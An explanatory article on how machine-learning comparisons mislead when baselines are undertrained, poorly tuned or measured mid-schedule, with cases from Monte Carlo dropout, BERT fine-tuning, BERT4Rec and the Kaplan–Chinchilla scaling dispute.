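# Undertrained and low-data baselines: how machine-learning comparisons reach false conclusions

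## Methods, baselines and training runs

Machine learning means fitting a computer model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. The field advances mostly by comparing methods. Researchers test a new method, such as a network design, a training algorithm or a way of selecting data, on the same task as a *baseline*, an existing method used as a reference point. If the new method scores better, they report an improvement.

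A comparison can mislead when its baseline is *undertrained*, meaning that the experimenters stopped training it when longer training or better settings would still have improved the result materially. *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018) gives an example. Rival methods had beaten an older technique, Monte Carlo dropout, when it was trained for only 40 passes through the data. After 4,000 passes, it matched or beat most of them.

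### A training run

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer draws a small batch of examples from the training set, runs the network on them, and scores the output with a single number, the *loss*, which is lower when the output is better. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

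An algorithm called the optimizer then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A *step* is one of these updates. An *epoch* is one pass through the training set, so with 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps.

The *learning rate* sets the size of each weight update. A rate that is too small makes little progress per step, and one that is too large makes the loss fluctuate or diverge. Most runs therefore follow a *learning-rate schedule*, often a short warmup from near zero followed by a long decay. Many runs also use *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step. Researchers must choose these settings, called *hyperparameters*, before training begins, because the network does not learn them from the data. A complete set of hyperparameter values is a *configuration*.

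Two plots with similar names are common in this literature. A *training curve* shows performance against steps, epochs or compute within a run. It typically changes quickly at first and then flattens, and *convergence* is the point after which more training no longer changes the result much. A *learning curve* shows final performance against the size of the training set, so each point needs a separate run.

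### Overfitting and held-out data

The aim of training is for a model to perform well on examples outside the training set. A network with enough parameters can fall short of this by *overfitting*, which means fitting accidental features of its training examples. In the usual account, training loss keeps falling while loss on new examples levels off and then rises.

Training loss and test error can rank methods in opposite orders. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with each of two common optimizers, Nesterov momentum and AdamW. AdamW reached the lower training loss but misclassified more of the test images, 4.07% against 3.76% for Nesterov.

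For this reason researchers keep two separate sets of data out of training. The *validation set* is for making choices. The experimenter trains under several configurations, scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. The *tuning budget* is the number of configurations tried, or the compute spent trying them. The validation set can also be used to decide when to stop training. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) describes early stopping, in which training ends once the validation score starts to get worse. Alternatively, the experimenter can save copies of the model throughout the run and keep the one with the best validation score. If copies are saved frequently, longer training should never make the reported result worse, according to Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, so overfitting is a poor reason to cut a baseline's training short.

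The *test set* is for reporting results, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) stresses that it should be used only once. The best of many configurations owes part of its validation score to luck, and the score therefore overstates its performance. The most common version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). The organizers never released the test labels, so most papers report validation scores, which Mucsányi and colleagues consider less trustworthy.

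*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) sets out the theory of how much reusing a test set can distort scores. If an experimenter fixes k models in advance and scores them on n held-out examples, the errors in the scores are of the order of √(log k / n). If earlier scores guide the choice of later models, the bias can grow to the order of √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 examples, these are roughly 2 and 10 percentage points. In practice the bias has been smaller than this worst case, and replications suggest that popular benchmarks remain usable after years of heavy reuse.

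### What a comparison holds fixed

It helps to write the outcome of a run as a function,

error = R(m, s, t, c),

where m is the method, s the size of the training set, t the number of steps and c the configuration. (Chance enters too, through the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so careful experimenters repeat each run.) A comparison changes m, fixes some of the other three, and makes a claim that usually reaches beyond the values it fixed. Two optimizers may have met on one dataset, at one length and under one configuration, while the abstract announces that one optimizer is better.

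Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole, Dahl and colleagues, 2023) divides hyperparameters into three kinds in its chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance*. A *scientific* hyperparameter is one whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. A *nuisance* hyperparameter is one that the experimenter must tune separately for each competitor to make the comparison fair. A *fixed* hyperparameter keeps the same value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold at other values. In a test of whether deeper networks do better, depth is scientific and the learning rate is a nuisance, because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture.

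Comparing two methods under the same nuisance hyperparameters is often unfair to one of them. Even a single method has no one configuration that suits every task. Dahl and colleagues sampled 100 configurations for each of four optimizers and looked for the one that held up best across eight tasks. On at least one task, even that configuration did worse than the best configuration for the task, by 17% to 24% depending on the optimizer. A shared configuration tends to favor the method it was originally chosen for, and in a paper that proposes a new method, that is often the new method.

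Weak settings on a baseline make a new method look better than it is, but weak settings can also hide a good method, whether it is new or an old one about to be discarded. Dahl and colleagues showed this by changing one small detail of the image classifier described above, the stride of its last block (how far its filters move between readings). Nesterov's test error rose from 3.76% to 7.26%, while AdamW's rose only from 4.07% to 4.20%. The change had only made the start of training unstable, and with 1,000 steps of warmup Nesterov's error fell back to 3.78%, again below AdamW's. Without that warmup, the comparison would have led to the false conclusion that AdamW is much the better optimizer for this network.

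### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose now that the experimenter has tuned c properly for both methods and that s is the same for both. The number of steps is still free, and "the new method is better" can mean three different things:

- *Better at this budget*: after a stated amount of training, the new method has the lower error.
- *Faster to the same result*: the new method needs less training to reach a stated error.
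- *Better however long both train*: the lowest error that the new method ever reaches is below the lowest that the baseline ever reaches.

The invented figures below give the test error of two methods. Each entry comes from a separate run, with settings tuned for that length.

| Steps | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 34% |
| 20,000 | 24% | 20% |
| 40,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 80,000 | 16% | 15% |
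| 160,000 | 15% | 15% |
| 320,000 | 15% | 15% |

After 10,000 training steps, the baseline has the lower error. The new method reaches 20% error sooner, in 20,000 steps rather than the baseline's 40,000. If both train until their error stops falling, they tie at 15%. Comparing the same two methods can therefore lead to three different conclusions, and an author who had only one row of the table would not see the other two.

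The claim about speed can be expressed as a *speedup factor*, which is how many times more training data or compute the baseline needs to reach the new method's loss (or, here, its error). It is 2× at 20% error but below 1× at 30%, because the baseline reaches 30% first. A speedup factor therefore means little without its target. Curves from real experiments are also less tidy than these. Dahl and colleagues plotted two runs of the same optimizer on ImageNet that finished at 24.0% and 24.4% validation error, and the lead switched between them several times during training.

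Mixing claims about speed with claims about final quality can make a method look better than its baseline when it isn't. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ImageNet twice, once for runs of 186,666 steps and once for 233,333. The search picked the same hyperparameters both times, and over 20 repeats the median best validation error was 22.7% for the short runs and 22.6% for the long ones. If the long run is treated as the baseline and the short one as the new method, the new method appears to get practically the same result in 20% fewer steps, even though both use the same algorithm. Published baselines tend to resemble the long run, because researchers wanted the best final score and had no reason to look for the shortest run that would reach it. Such a result can support a claim about final quality, but using it as evidence about speed is unfair to the baseline.

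### A formula for the loss

For language models there is a simple formula that turns "how much would more training have helped?" into arithmetic. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens and described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that they estimated from the runs.

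E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss that a network with N parameters would have even if it were perfectly trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, so undertraining increases this term. The models in the study saw each token at most about once, so D measures both training length and training-set size, replacing the s and t of the earlier function. The formula does not cover runs that go over the same text many times.

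The constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original estimates fitted them badly. The poor fit was due partly to rounding and partly to the fitting program stopping before convergence, because the original team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Some of them are imprecise (the standard error of B is about 1,300), so they suit illustration better than exact prediction.

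A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a size term of 0.357, a data term of 0.356 and a loss of 2.530. With only 5 billion tokens, the data term rises to 0.591 and the loss to 2.765. With 80 billion tokens, the data term falls to 0.214 and the loss to 2.389. Unlimited data would lower the loss to 2.174, the minimum for a model of this size.

The 20 tokens per parameter in this example is the study's best-known result. Training N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so at a fixed budget a model twice as large gets half as many tokens. The loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, because a small shift between parameters and tokens then gains nothing. Since α and β are nearly the same, the two penalties, A/N^α and B/D^β, should be about equal at that point. For the compute in the example, the refitted constants give an optimum of about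 0.94 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens, or 23 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. With the refitted constants, Gopher's data penalty (0.132) is more than twice its size penalty (0.050). They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The result corrected earlier scaling laws that had favored size over data.

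The *Chinchilla ratio* of a run is its number of training tokens per parameter divided by Chinchilla's recommended figure of roughly 20, so a run at 8× has about 160 tokens per parameter. The figure held up in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, where Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three conflicting ways to count the parameters in the original models, differing by up to 15.2%, and got about 20 with each. But it does not apply to every kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that models that generate text by gradually filling in noise do best, at a given compute, with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla prescribes and a correspondingly smaller network. When such a model is compared with an ordinary one at 20 tokens per parameter, only the ordinary one is near its best.

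The formula also assumes well-tuned settings. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the lowest-loss configuration for each model size N and token count D before fitting the curve. A badly tuned baseline has a higher loss than the curve predicts, and more tokens alone may not fix this.

A compute-optimal training run can end before the model has converged. The billion-parameter model in the example is almost exactly at the recommended ratio, yet four times as much data would still lower its loss by 0.14. It is a reasonable baseline for the claim that a new method is better at that budget, but it is undertrained for the claim that the method is better however long both train.

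## Stopping the baseline too early

Suppose that a baseline's test error after t epochs is 10 + 40·exp(−t/30) percent and a new method's is 10 + 40·exp(−t/10) percent. Both start at 50% and approach 10%, but the new method reaches any error in between in a third of the epochs. It leads by about 15 points after 20 epochs and by 0.05 points after 200. The lead peaks between epochs 16 and 17, so an experimenter who stops both runs at epoch 20 measures it near its maximum.

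Now give the baseline a slightly better floor, 9% instead of 10%, and keep its start at 50%. Its error becomes 9 + 41·exp(−t/30).

| Epoch | New method | Baseline with floor 10 | Baseline with floor 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.41% | 30.54% | 30.05% |
| 50 | 10.27% | 17.56% | 16.74% |
| 100 | 10.00% | 11.43% | 10.46% |
| 200 | 10.00% | 10.05% | 9.05% |

The training curves of the new method and the better baseline cross at about epoch 111, and from then on the baseline is ahead. There is no sign of this at epoch 20, when the two baselines are half a point apart, although one will end level with the new method and the other will beat it. The experimenter could see that the baseline's error was still falling by about 0.7 points per epoch, which is enough to call it undertrained but not to predict where its curve would end. Real training curves can also get worse before they get better, which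 is one danger of judging supervised fine-tuning (SFT, further training of a pretrained model on example answers) after a single epoch.

The error grows if the two methods train for different lengths. Comparing the baseline at epoch 20 with the new method at epoch 200 gives a gap of 20.5 points. Nearly all of that gap comes from the extra training, because the baseline with floor 10 would improve by almost as much if it also trained to epoch 200.

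### Monte Carlo dropout

A mismatch of this kind occurred in Bayesian deep learning, which tries to build networks that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training. The network makes many predictions for the same input, each with different units switched off, and the spread of these predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

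Researchers in the field often tested their methods on a group of public regression datasets, where the network predicts a number such as the strength of a concrete mix. They used two settings. In what Mukhoti and colleagues call the timed setting, every network trained for 40 epochs, and researchers compared training times as well as scores. In the other, the networks trained to convergence. The published scores for Monte Carlo dropout came from the timed setting, but a method called VMG was trained to convergence and compared with those scores. Two later methods, HS-BNN and PBP-MV, were then compared only with VMG.

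Mukhoti and colleagues retrained the dropout networks for 4,000 epochs on nine datasets, once with hyperparameters chosen the same way as in the original dropout work and once with a grid search over two settings, scored on a validation set. The figures below are average test errors (root mean squared error) on five of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs | Dropout, 4,000 epochs and grid search | VMG | PBP-MV |
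|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.89 | 5.08 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 3.94 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

VMG had a lower error than 40-epoch dropout on seven of the nine datasets, but against the tuned 4,000-epoch version it was ahead on two, level on three and behind on four. PBP-MV kept more of its lead. It also beat 40-epoch dropout on seven datasets, and it still beat the tuned version on four, including Protein and Energy. On the other measure commonly used in the field, which rewards good estimates of uncertainty, PBP-MV stayed ahead on five.

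Short training explains only part of these results. HS-BNN had a higher error than even the 40-epoch dropout networks on seven datasets, so comparing them directly would have shown its weakness without any retraining. Tuning also contributed. On Energy, the longer run lowered the error by 0.58 and the grid search lowered it by another 0.54, but on Wine neither made any real difference.

The study calls for some caution because it retuned only dropout, taking the rivals' scores from their own papers, and because one of its three researchers, Yarin Gal, had helped develop Monte Carlo dropout and had an interest in its reputation. Neither affects the main finding, which compares dropout with itself. Training the networks for longer cut dropout's error on Yacht from 1.11 to 0.70.

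### Few examples, few steps

Many researchers fix the length of a run in epochs, and this is risky on small datasets. The number of steps is

steps = epochs × examples / batch size.

Training for 3 epochs with batches of 32 takes 9,375 steps on 100,000 examples, but only about 94 on 1,000. The model updates its weights once per step, so a number of epochs that trains it adequately on the large dataset can leave it barely trained on the small one. Reaching 9,375 steps with 1,000 examples would take 300 epochs.

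Researchers adapted BERT, a language model from Google, to new tasks by training it further on labeled examples, a step called fine-tuning. For some years they usually fine-tuned it for three epochs, following its creators' recommendation. Results on small datasets were erratic, and researchers published several remedies. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested how much such remedies still helped when BERT was trained properly.

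One remedy was to reset the top few layers of BERT to random values before fine-tuning, on the theory that these layers are too specialized to BERT's original training task. An experiment compared this with ordinary fine-tuning at three epochs, then let both methods train for longer, with run lengths of 200 to 3,200 steps chosen by validation score. Every run had ten validation checks, so longer runs did not get more chances to pick a checkpoint that scored well by luck. Each final figure is an average over 20 random seeds.

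The largest change was on MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With the training set cut to 1,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored 52.2% after three epochs and the reset version scored 66.4%, a lead of 14.2 points. With longer training, ordinary fine-tuning reached 67.5% and the reset version 68.8%, reducing the lead to 1.3 points. On QQP, where the model must recognize duplicate questions, the lead shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2. Most of the apparent gain from resetting layers therefore came from faster training, though a small difference in final accuracy remained on some tasks.

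On the full versions of two other datasets, CoLA and MRPC, ordinary fine-tuning scored slightly lower after longer runs (62.4 against 63.0, and 90.5 against 90.8), but these differences are within the variation between seeds. Both datasets have several thousand examples, so three epochs already gave the model many more steps.

Zhang and colleagues also found a fault in the optimizer that many BERT users had adopted, and the small number of steps made it much worse. The optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Standard Adam corrects for this, but the version released with BERT did not. With the usual settings, step t was too large by a factor of

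(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t).

The updates are 6.5 times too large at step 10 and still 3.3 times too large at step 96. By step 3,000 they are within 3% of the correct size. A run of 9,375 steps therefore has plenty of time to recover, whereas in a run of 96 steps every update is more than three times too large. On RTE, a small dataset, 48% of the runs with the faulty optimizer ended below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The run-length comparisons above all used the corrected optimizer, so the two problems are separate, although longer training could eventually make up for the faulty optimizer too.

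The team then retested several published remedies with the correction in place. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values, which earlier work had recommended, no longer gave a noticeable benefit. First fine-tuning the model on a larger related dataset still helped, raising accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 81.8%, while longer training alone reached 72.3%. However, it was the only one of these remedies that needed extra labeled data.

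### BERT4Rec as a baseline

When researchers reuse a baseline, the same fault can spread to many papers. BERT4Rec, a network published in 2019, recommends the next item to a user, such as a film, from the sequence of the user's earlier choices. The BERT4Rec paper reported that the network beat an earlier one, SASRec, on all four datasets tested, and BERT4Rec became a common baseline. Later papers disagreed about which of the two was better.

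In *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation*, Petrov and Macdonald (2022) reviewed the 370 papers that cited BERT4Rec and found 40 peer-reviewed ones that compared it with SASRec. These papers contained 134 comparisons. Petrov and Macdonald counted a win only if a model was better on every metric in the comparison. BERT4Rec won 86 times and SASRec 32 times, with 16 ties. The papers contradicted one another even on the same dataset.

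The main suspected cause was the default training length. The original BERT4Rec code stops after 400,000 steps unless the user changes the setting. Petrov and Macdonald ran it for between 200,000 and 12.8 million steps on MovieLens-1M, a set of about a million film ratings. The default run took about 44 minutes and fell well short of the published results. Reproducing them took almost 11 hours of training for one metric and 21 hours for another, about 15 and 30 times as long as the default run.

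Stopping too early was enough to change which model scored higher. On MovieLens-1M, the default BERT4Rec run had a Recall@10 of 15.2%, below SASRec's 19.9%. Recall@10 is the share of users whose actual next item is in the model's top ten. Petrov and Macdonald also wrote their own version of BERT4Rec, which stopped only after 200 epochs without improvement on the validation data. It scored 25.8% with the same limit of 50 past items per user as SASRec, and 28.2% with a limit of 100.

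They then looked up what four other papers had reported for BERT4Rec on the same dataset and metric.

| Best model in the paper | Its Recall@10 | The paper's BERT4Rec baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec+ | 22.4% | 16.0% |
| LightSANs | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| NOVA-BERT | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| DuoRec | 29.4% | 13.2% |

GRU4Rec+ and LightSANs score lower than the better-trained BERT4Rec, which reaches 28.2%. DuoRec scored more than twice as high as its published BERT4Rec baseline, but it beats the better-trained version by only 1.2 points. These comparisons use scores from different laboratories' code, and Petrov and Macdonald caution that such small margins need a direct test. Training length also does not fully explain the failed replications. On a dataset of beauty products, Petrov and Macdonald tried up to 16 times the default training and still could not reach the published scores.

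BERT4Rec is slow to train partly because it hides some of the items in each user's history, commonly a fifth, and learns only from predicting those. SASRec makes a prediction at every position in the sequence, so it gets more training signal from each pass through the data. If both networks train for the same modest number of epochs, BERT4Rec is at a disadvantage.

SASRec later turned out to be the neglected baseline. At each position, the standard SASRec learns by comparing the correct item with one randomly chosen wrong item, whereas BERT4Rec compares it with the whole catalog. In *Turning Dross Into Gold Loss*, Klenitskiy and Vasilev (2023) trained SASRec with BERT4Rec's loss function. They confirmed that BERT4Rec beats the standard SASRec, but their modified SASRec beat BERT4Rec on four of five datasets. On MovieLens-1M, its recall was 31.5%, compared with 28.4% for BERT4Rec, and it trained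 in 540 seconds instead of 1,409.

Klenitskiy and Vasilev took care not to undertrain BERT4Rec, allowing it up to 200 epochs and SASRec only 100. Even so, BERT4Rec's best epoch on MovieLens-1M was 197, so it may still have been improving when it reached the limit. On the other four datasets, its best epoch came between 21 and 87, and the modified SASRec was still ahead on three of them.

### Faster starts and lower ceilings

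In the dropout and BERT4Rec cases, other researchers found the problem years after the original papers, but researchers can also check for it when they introduce a method. In *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, Chen and Chen (2025) introduced a method for state space models, which are networks that process a sequence by passing it through learned filters. The method sets the filters before training so that they respond most strongly to the frequencies that best predict the labels. In their main experiments, which had fixed training budgets, it usually helped when data were scarce. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, accuracy across the smaller training sets averaged 67.4% with the method and 56.3% without it.

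Chen and Chen then repeated the digit experiment with 2.15% of the training data, extending the runs from 30 epochs to 100 and using five matched seeds. The new method reached 80% accuracy after 20.0 epochs on average, and the baseline after 34.2. By this measure, the new method learned about 1.7 times as fast. At the end of training it led by 0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so it had no detectable advantage in final accuracy. The original 30-epoch limit typically stopped training after the new method had reached 80% but before the baseline had. Chen and Chen describe the benefit as better early learning that does not necessarily lead to higher accuracy after long training.

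Sometimes the method that learns more slowly ends up ahead. *Variational-Ising-Attention* (Wang, 2026) compared two variants of a network that predicts which parts of a protein touch each other. After 80 epochs, the top-ranked prediction was correct for 92.5% of proteins with the first variant and 89.6% with the second. After 300 epochs, the first variant scored 89.1% and the second 91.7%. On a second measure, the order stayed the same throughout. Wang gives only one figure for each run length, so part of the reversal may be due to chance.

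There is stronger evidence from reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model attempts problems and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training recipes, mostly on mathematics problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. They described each training curve with a formula that separates the ceiling from the speed:

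R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after C units of compute, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example of curves that cross, two recipes both start at 0.30 with B = 1. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 0.65 and reaches half its gain after 2,000. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the fast recipe leads by 0.500 to 0.475. The curves meet at 5,000 GPU-hours, and by 20,000 the slow recipe leads by 0.618 to 0.586. A laboratory that tested both for 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the recipe with the lower ceiling.

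Khatri and colleagues found this pattern when they varied how much text the model could generate for each problem. A longer limit slowed early progress but led to better results later. *Predictable Scaling of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports fitted ceilings of 0.610 for the shorter limit and 0.645 for the longer one. Repeated runs of the same recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for each ceiling, so the difference is probably real. Batch size had a similar effect. Small batches looked better at first, but larger ones overtook them as compute grew.

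Many other choices, however, mostly changed how quickly performance improved. Researchers had promoted several of these, such as the order of the problems or the way of averaging the loss, as ways to raise peak performance. A choice's effect on the ceiling also depends on the other settings. Calculating the model's output layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference once the team had combined all their preferred settings.

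The formula lets researchers compare ceilings without running every recipe to its limit. When the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. But the forecast depends on choosing the right curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, fitted to the same half of the run predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, while the actual curve was leveling off near 65%. The method also works only for stable recipes, and some that they tested stopped improving or got worse as training continued.

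### When a short budget is fair

A short training budget can be a deliberate part of a comparison. If a user can train for only 40 epochs, the method that is best after 40 epochs is the right one to use, regardless of how the methods would rank after 4,000. The dropout scores from the timed setting were fair evidence in their original comparison, which gave every method 40 epochs and took training time into account. They became misleading when other researchers set them beside results from networks trained to convergence.

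Chen and Chen's shorter runs likewise support the claim that a model is more accurate after 30 epochs on that much data, but not that it is more accurate in general. Claims about final accuracy also need care, because 4,000 epochs is still a fixed number and "trained to convergence" means little without a rule for deciding when a run has converged.

The unit of the training budget can also change which model wins. On Petrov and Macdonald's hardware, SASRec trained in about 5 minutes on MovieLens-1M and beat the default run of the original BERT4Rec code, which took 44 minutes. SASRec was the better choice for a user with an hour and only those two programs. But Petrov and Macdonald's own version of BERT4Rec reproduced the published scores in 48 minutes, while the original code needed up to 21 hours. A budget in hours therefore tests the quality of the code as well as the method. Counting epochs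 avoids that problem but favors networks that learn more from each pass over the data, as SASRec does.

A short training budget makes sense when training is expensive, as it is for large language models. On small datasets, expense is a weak reason to stop early, and the limit is often just a habit. The longest run Zhang and colleagues tried on 1,000 examples was 3,200 steps, about a third of what the customary three epochs would take on 100,000 examples.

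## Comparing models in the middle of a learning-rate schedule

Comparing two runs at the same number of steps is unfair if one has finished its learning-rate schedule and the other is only halfway through. Loss usually drops sharply as the learning rate falls towards zero, so a baseline measured before that drop looks worse than it would at the end of its schedule.

### Why the loss drops late

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) pictures the loss as a river valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. Training makes lasting progress by moving the weights along the floor. But each batch is a small sample of the data, so every step also pushes the weights partway up the sides.

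For a single steep direction, a short calculation gives the size of this effect. Let w be the distance from the floor and hw²/2 the extra loss at that distance, and let the gradient at each step carry random noise with variance σ². A step at learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w minus η times the noise. The variance V of w settles where

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²,

which gives V ≈ ησ²/(2h) when ηh is small. The average extra loss is then about ησ²/4. It is proportional to the learning rate, and more training at the same rate does not remove it.

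A high rate moves the weights along the floor faster, so most schedules keep the rate high early and lower it later. The cosine schedule, long the standard choice for language models, sets the rate after warmup to

η(t) = η_max × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2,

where T is the planned length of the run. Changing T changes the rate at nearly every step. Halfway through a long run the rate is still half its peak, while a run with half the planned length has already reached zero.

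A made-up formula shows how this affects a comparison. Suppose the loss is 2.5 + 2/√S + 0.3η, where η is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak and S is the sum of η over all steps so far, divided by 1,000. The middle term falls as the weights move along the valley floor, and the last term is the loss added by bouncing between the valley's sides.

| Planned length | Loss at step 50,000 | Loss at step 100,000 |
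|---|---|---|
| 50,000 steps | 2.90 | – |
| 100,000 steps | 2.96 | 2.78 |

At step 50,000 the longer run has moved further along the floor than the short run, but its loss is higher. Its loss drops by 0.18 in the second half of training, and 0.15 of that comes from the falling learning rate. The longer run doesn't reach 2.90, the short run's loss at step 50,000, until about step 60,000. An experimenter who labeled the short run "new method" and the longer run "baseline" would therefore report a 1.2× speedup, even though both runs use the same algorithm.

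The loss curve also flattens at the end of a schedule because the learning rate is almost zero, and this can be mistaken for convergence. In this example the loss falls by only 0.008 over the last 10,000 steps, yet a run planned for 200,000 steps would end 0.08 lower. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) notes that resumed cosine runs end up worse than runs given the right length from the start, so continuing the finished run is a poor test of whether it was undertrained.

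In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models predict human reading times better when their access to earlier words is limited, as human memory is. They trained their models for 10 epochs. To check their baseline, they retrained two of them for 20 epochs, an ordinary transformer (the standard language-model design) and one with a "forgetting" mechanism. They point out that the 10-epoch and 20-epoch runs already differ at epoch 10, because the longer run stretches the cosine schedule.

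A fair check compares the models at the end of each run. On the reading-time score, where higher is better, the forgetting model scored 479.6 after the 10-epoch run and 477.5 after the 20-epoch run, and the ordinary model scored 458.3 and 439.4. Longer training did not help either model, so the 10-epoch baseline was not undertrained on this measure, although the check used only one random seed.

### Kaplan, Hoffmann and the fixed schedule

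Unfinished schedules also feature in a well-known dispute over how to train language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that, as a developer's compute budget C grows, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, a model would be about 155 times larger but train on only 6.5 times as many tokens, stopping well short of convergence.

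Developers followed this advice for about two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Then Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a model trained with 1,000 times the compute should have about 32 times as many parameters and train on about 32 times as many tokens.

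They attributed part of the difference to learning-rate schedules. Kaplan's team had trained its models for a fixed 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, with a cosine schedule of the same length. It therefore took its losses for shorter training from the middle of a schedule, and these were higher than they would have been if the schedule had matched the shorter run. This makes short runs look less effective than they are. At small budgets, where the best run is short, the apparent optimum would shift towards smaller models trained on more tokens. Larger budgets would then seem to need few additional tokens, and most of the extra compute would seem best spent on model size.

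Hoffmann and colleagues backed this up by training models with cosine schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the run. Performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. They also trained each model size with four schedule lengths. At every level of compute, the run with the lowest loss was in the last 15% of its schedule.

Kaplan and colleagues tested learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and called the choice of schedule "mostly irrelevant", provided it met certain conditions. One condition was a final decay to a rate near zero, which a run in the middle of its schedule has not yet reached.

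Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this plausible and widely accepted explanation directly in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The best model size for a compute budget C grows as C^a, and the table gives the exponent a for two sets of training text. Kaplan's own value for a was 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for batch size.

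| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest change came from counting compute correctly. Kaplan's team had left out the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for each token. This layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in the largest models tested and about 90% in the smallest, so omitting it distorted the trend across sizes. When Schaeffer's team later introduced deliberate errors into Hoffmann's parameter counts, most did little harm, but additive or systematic errors could similarly make the otherwise flat ratio of tokens to parameters rise or fall.

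The next problem was warmup, which lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model in Kaplan's study. Some small models reached their best token count for a given compute budget before warmup ended. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent only slightly, from about 0.60 to 0.57. In the last row, the team removed the decay again, keeping the learning rate constant after warmup, and tuned the rate, the batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size. The exponent was then close to Hoffmann's 0.5.

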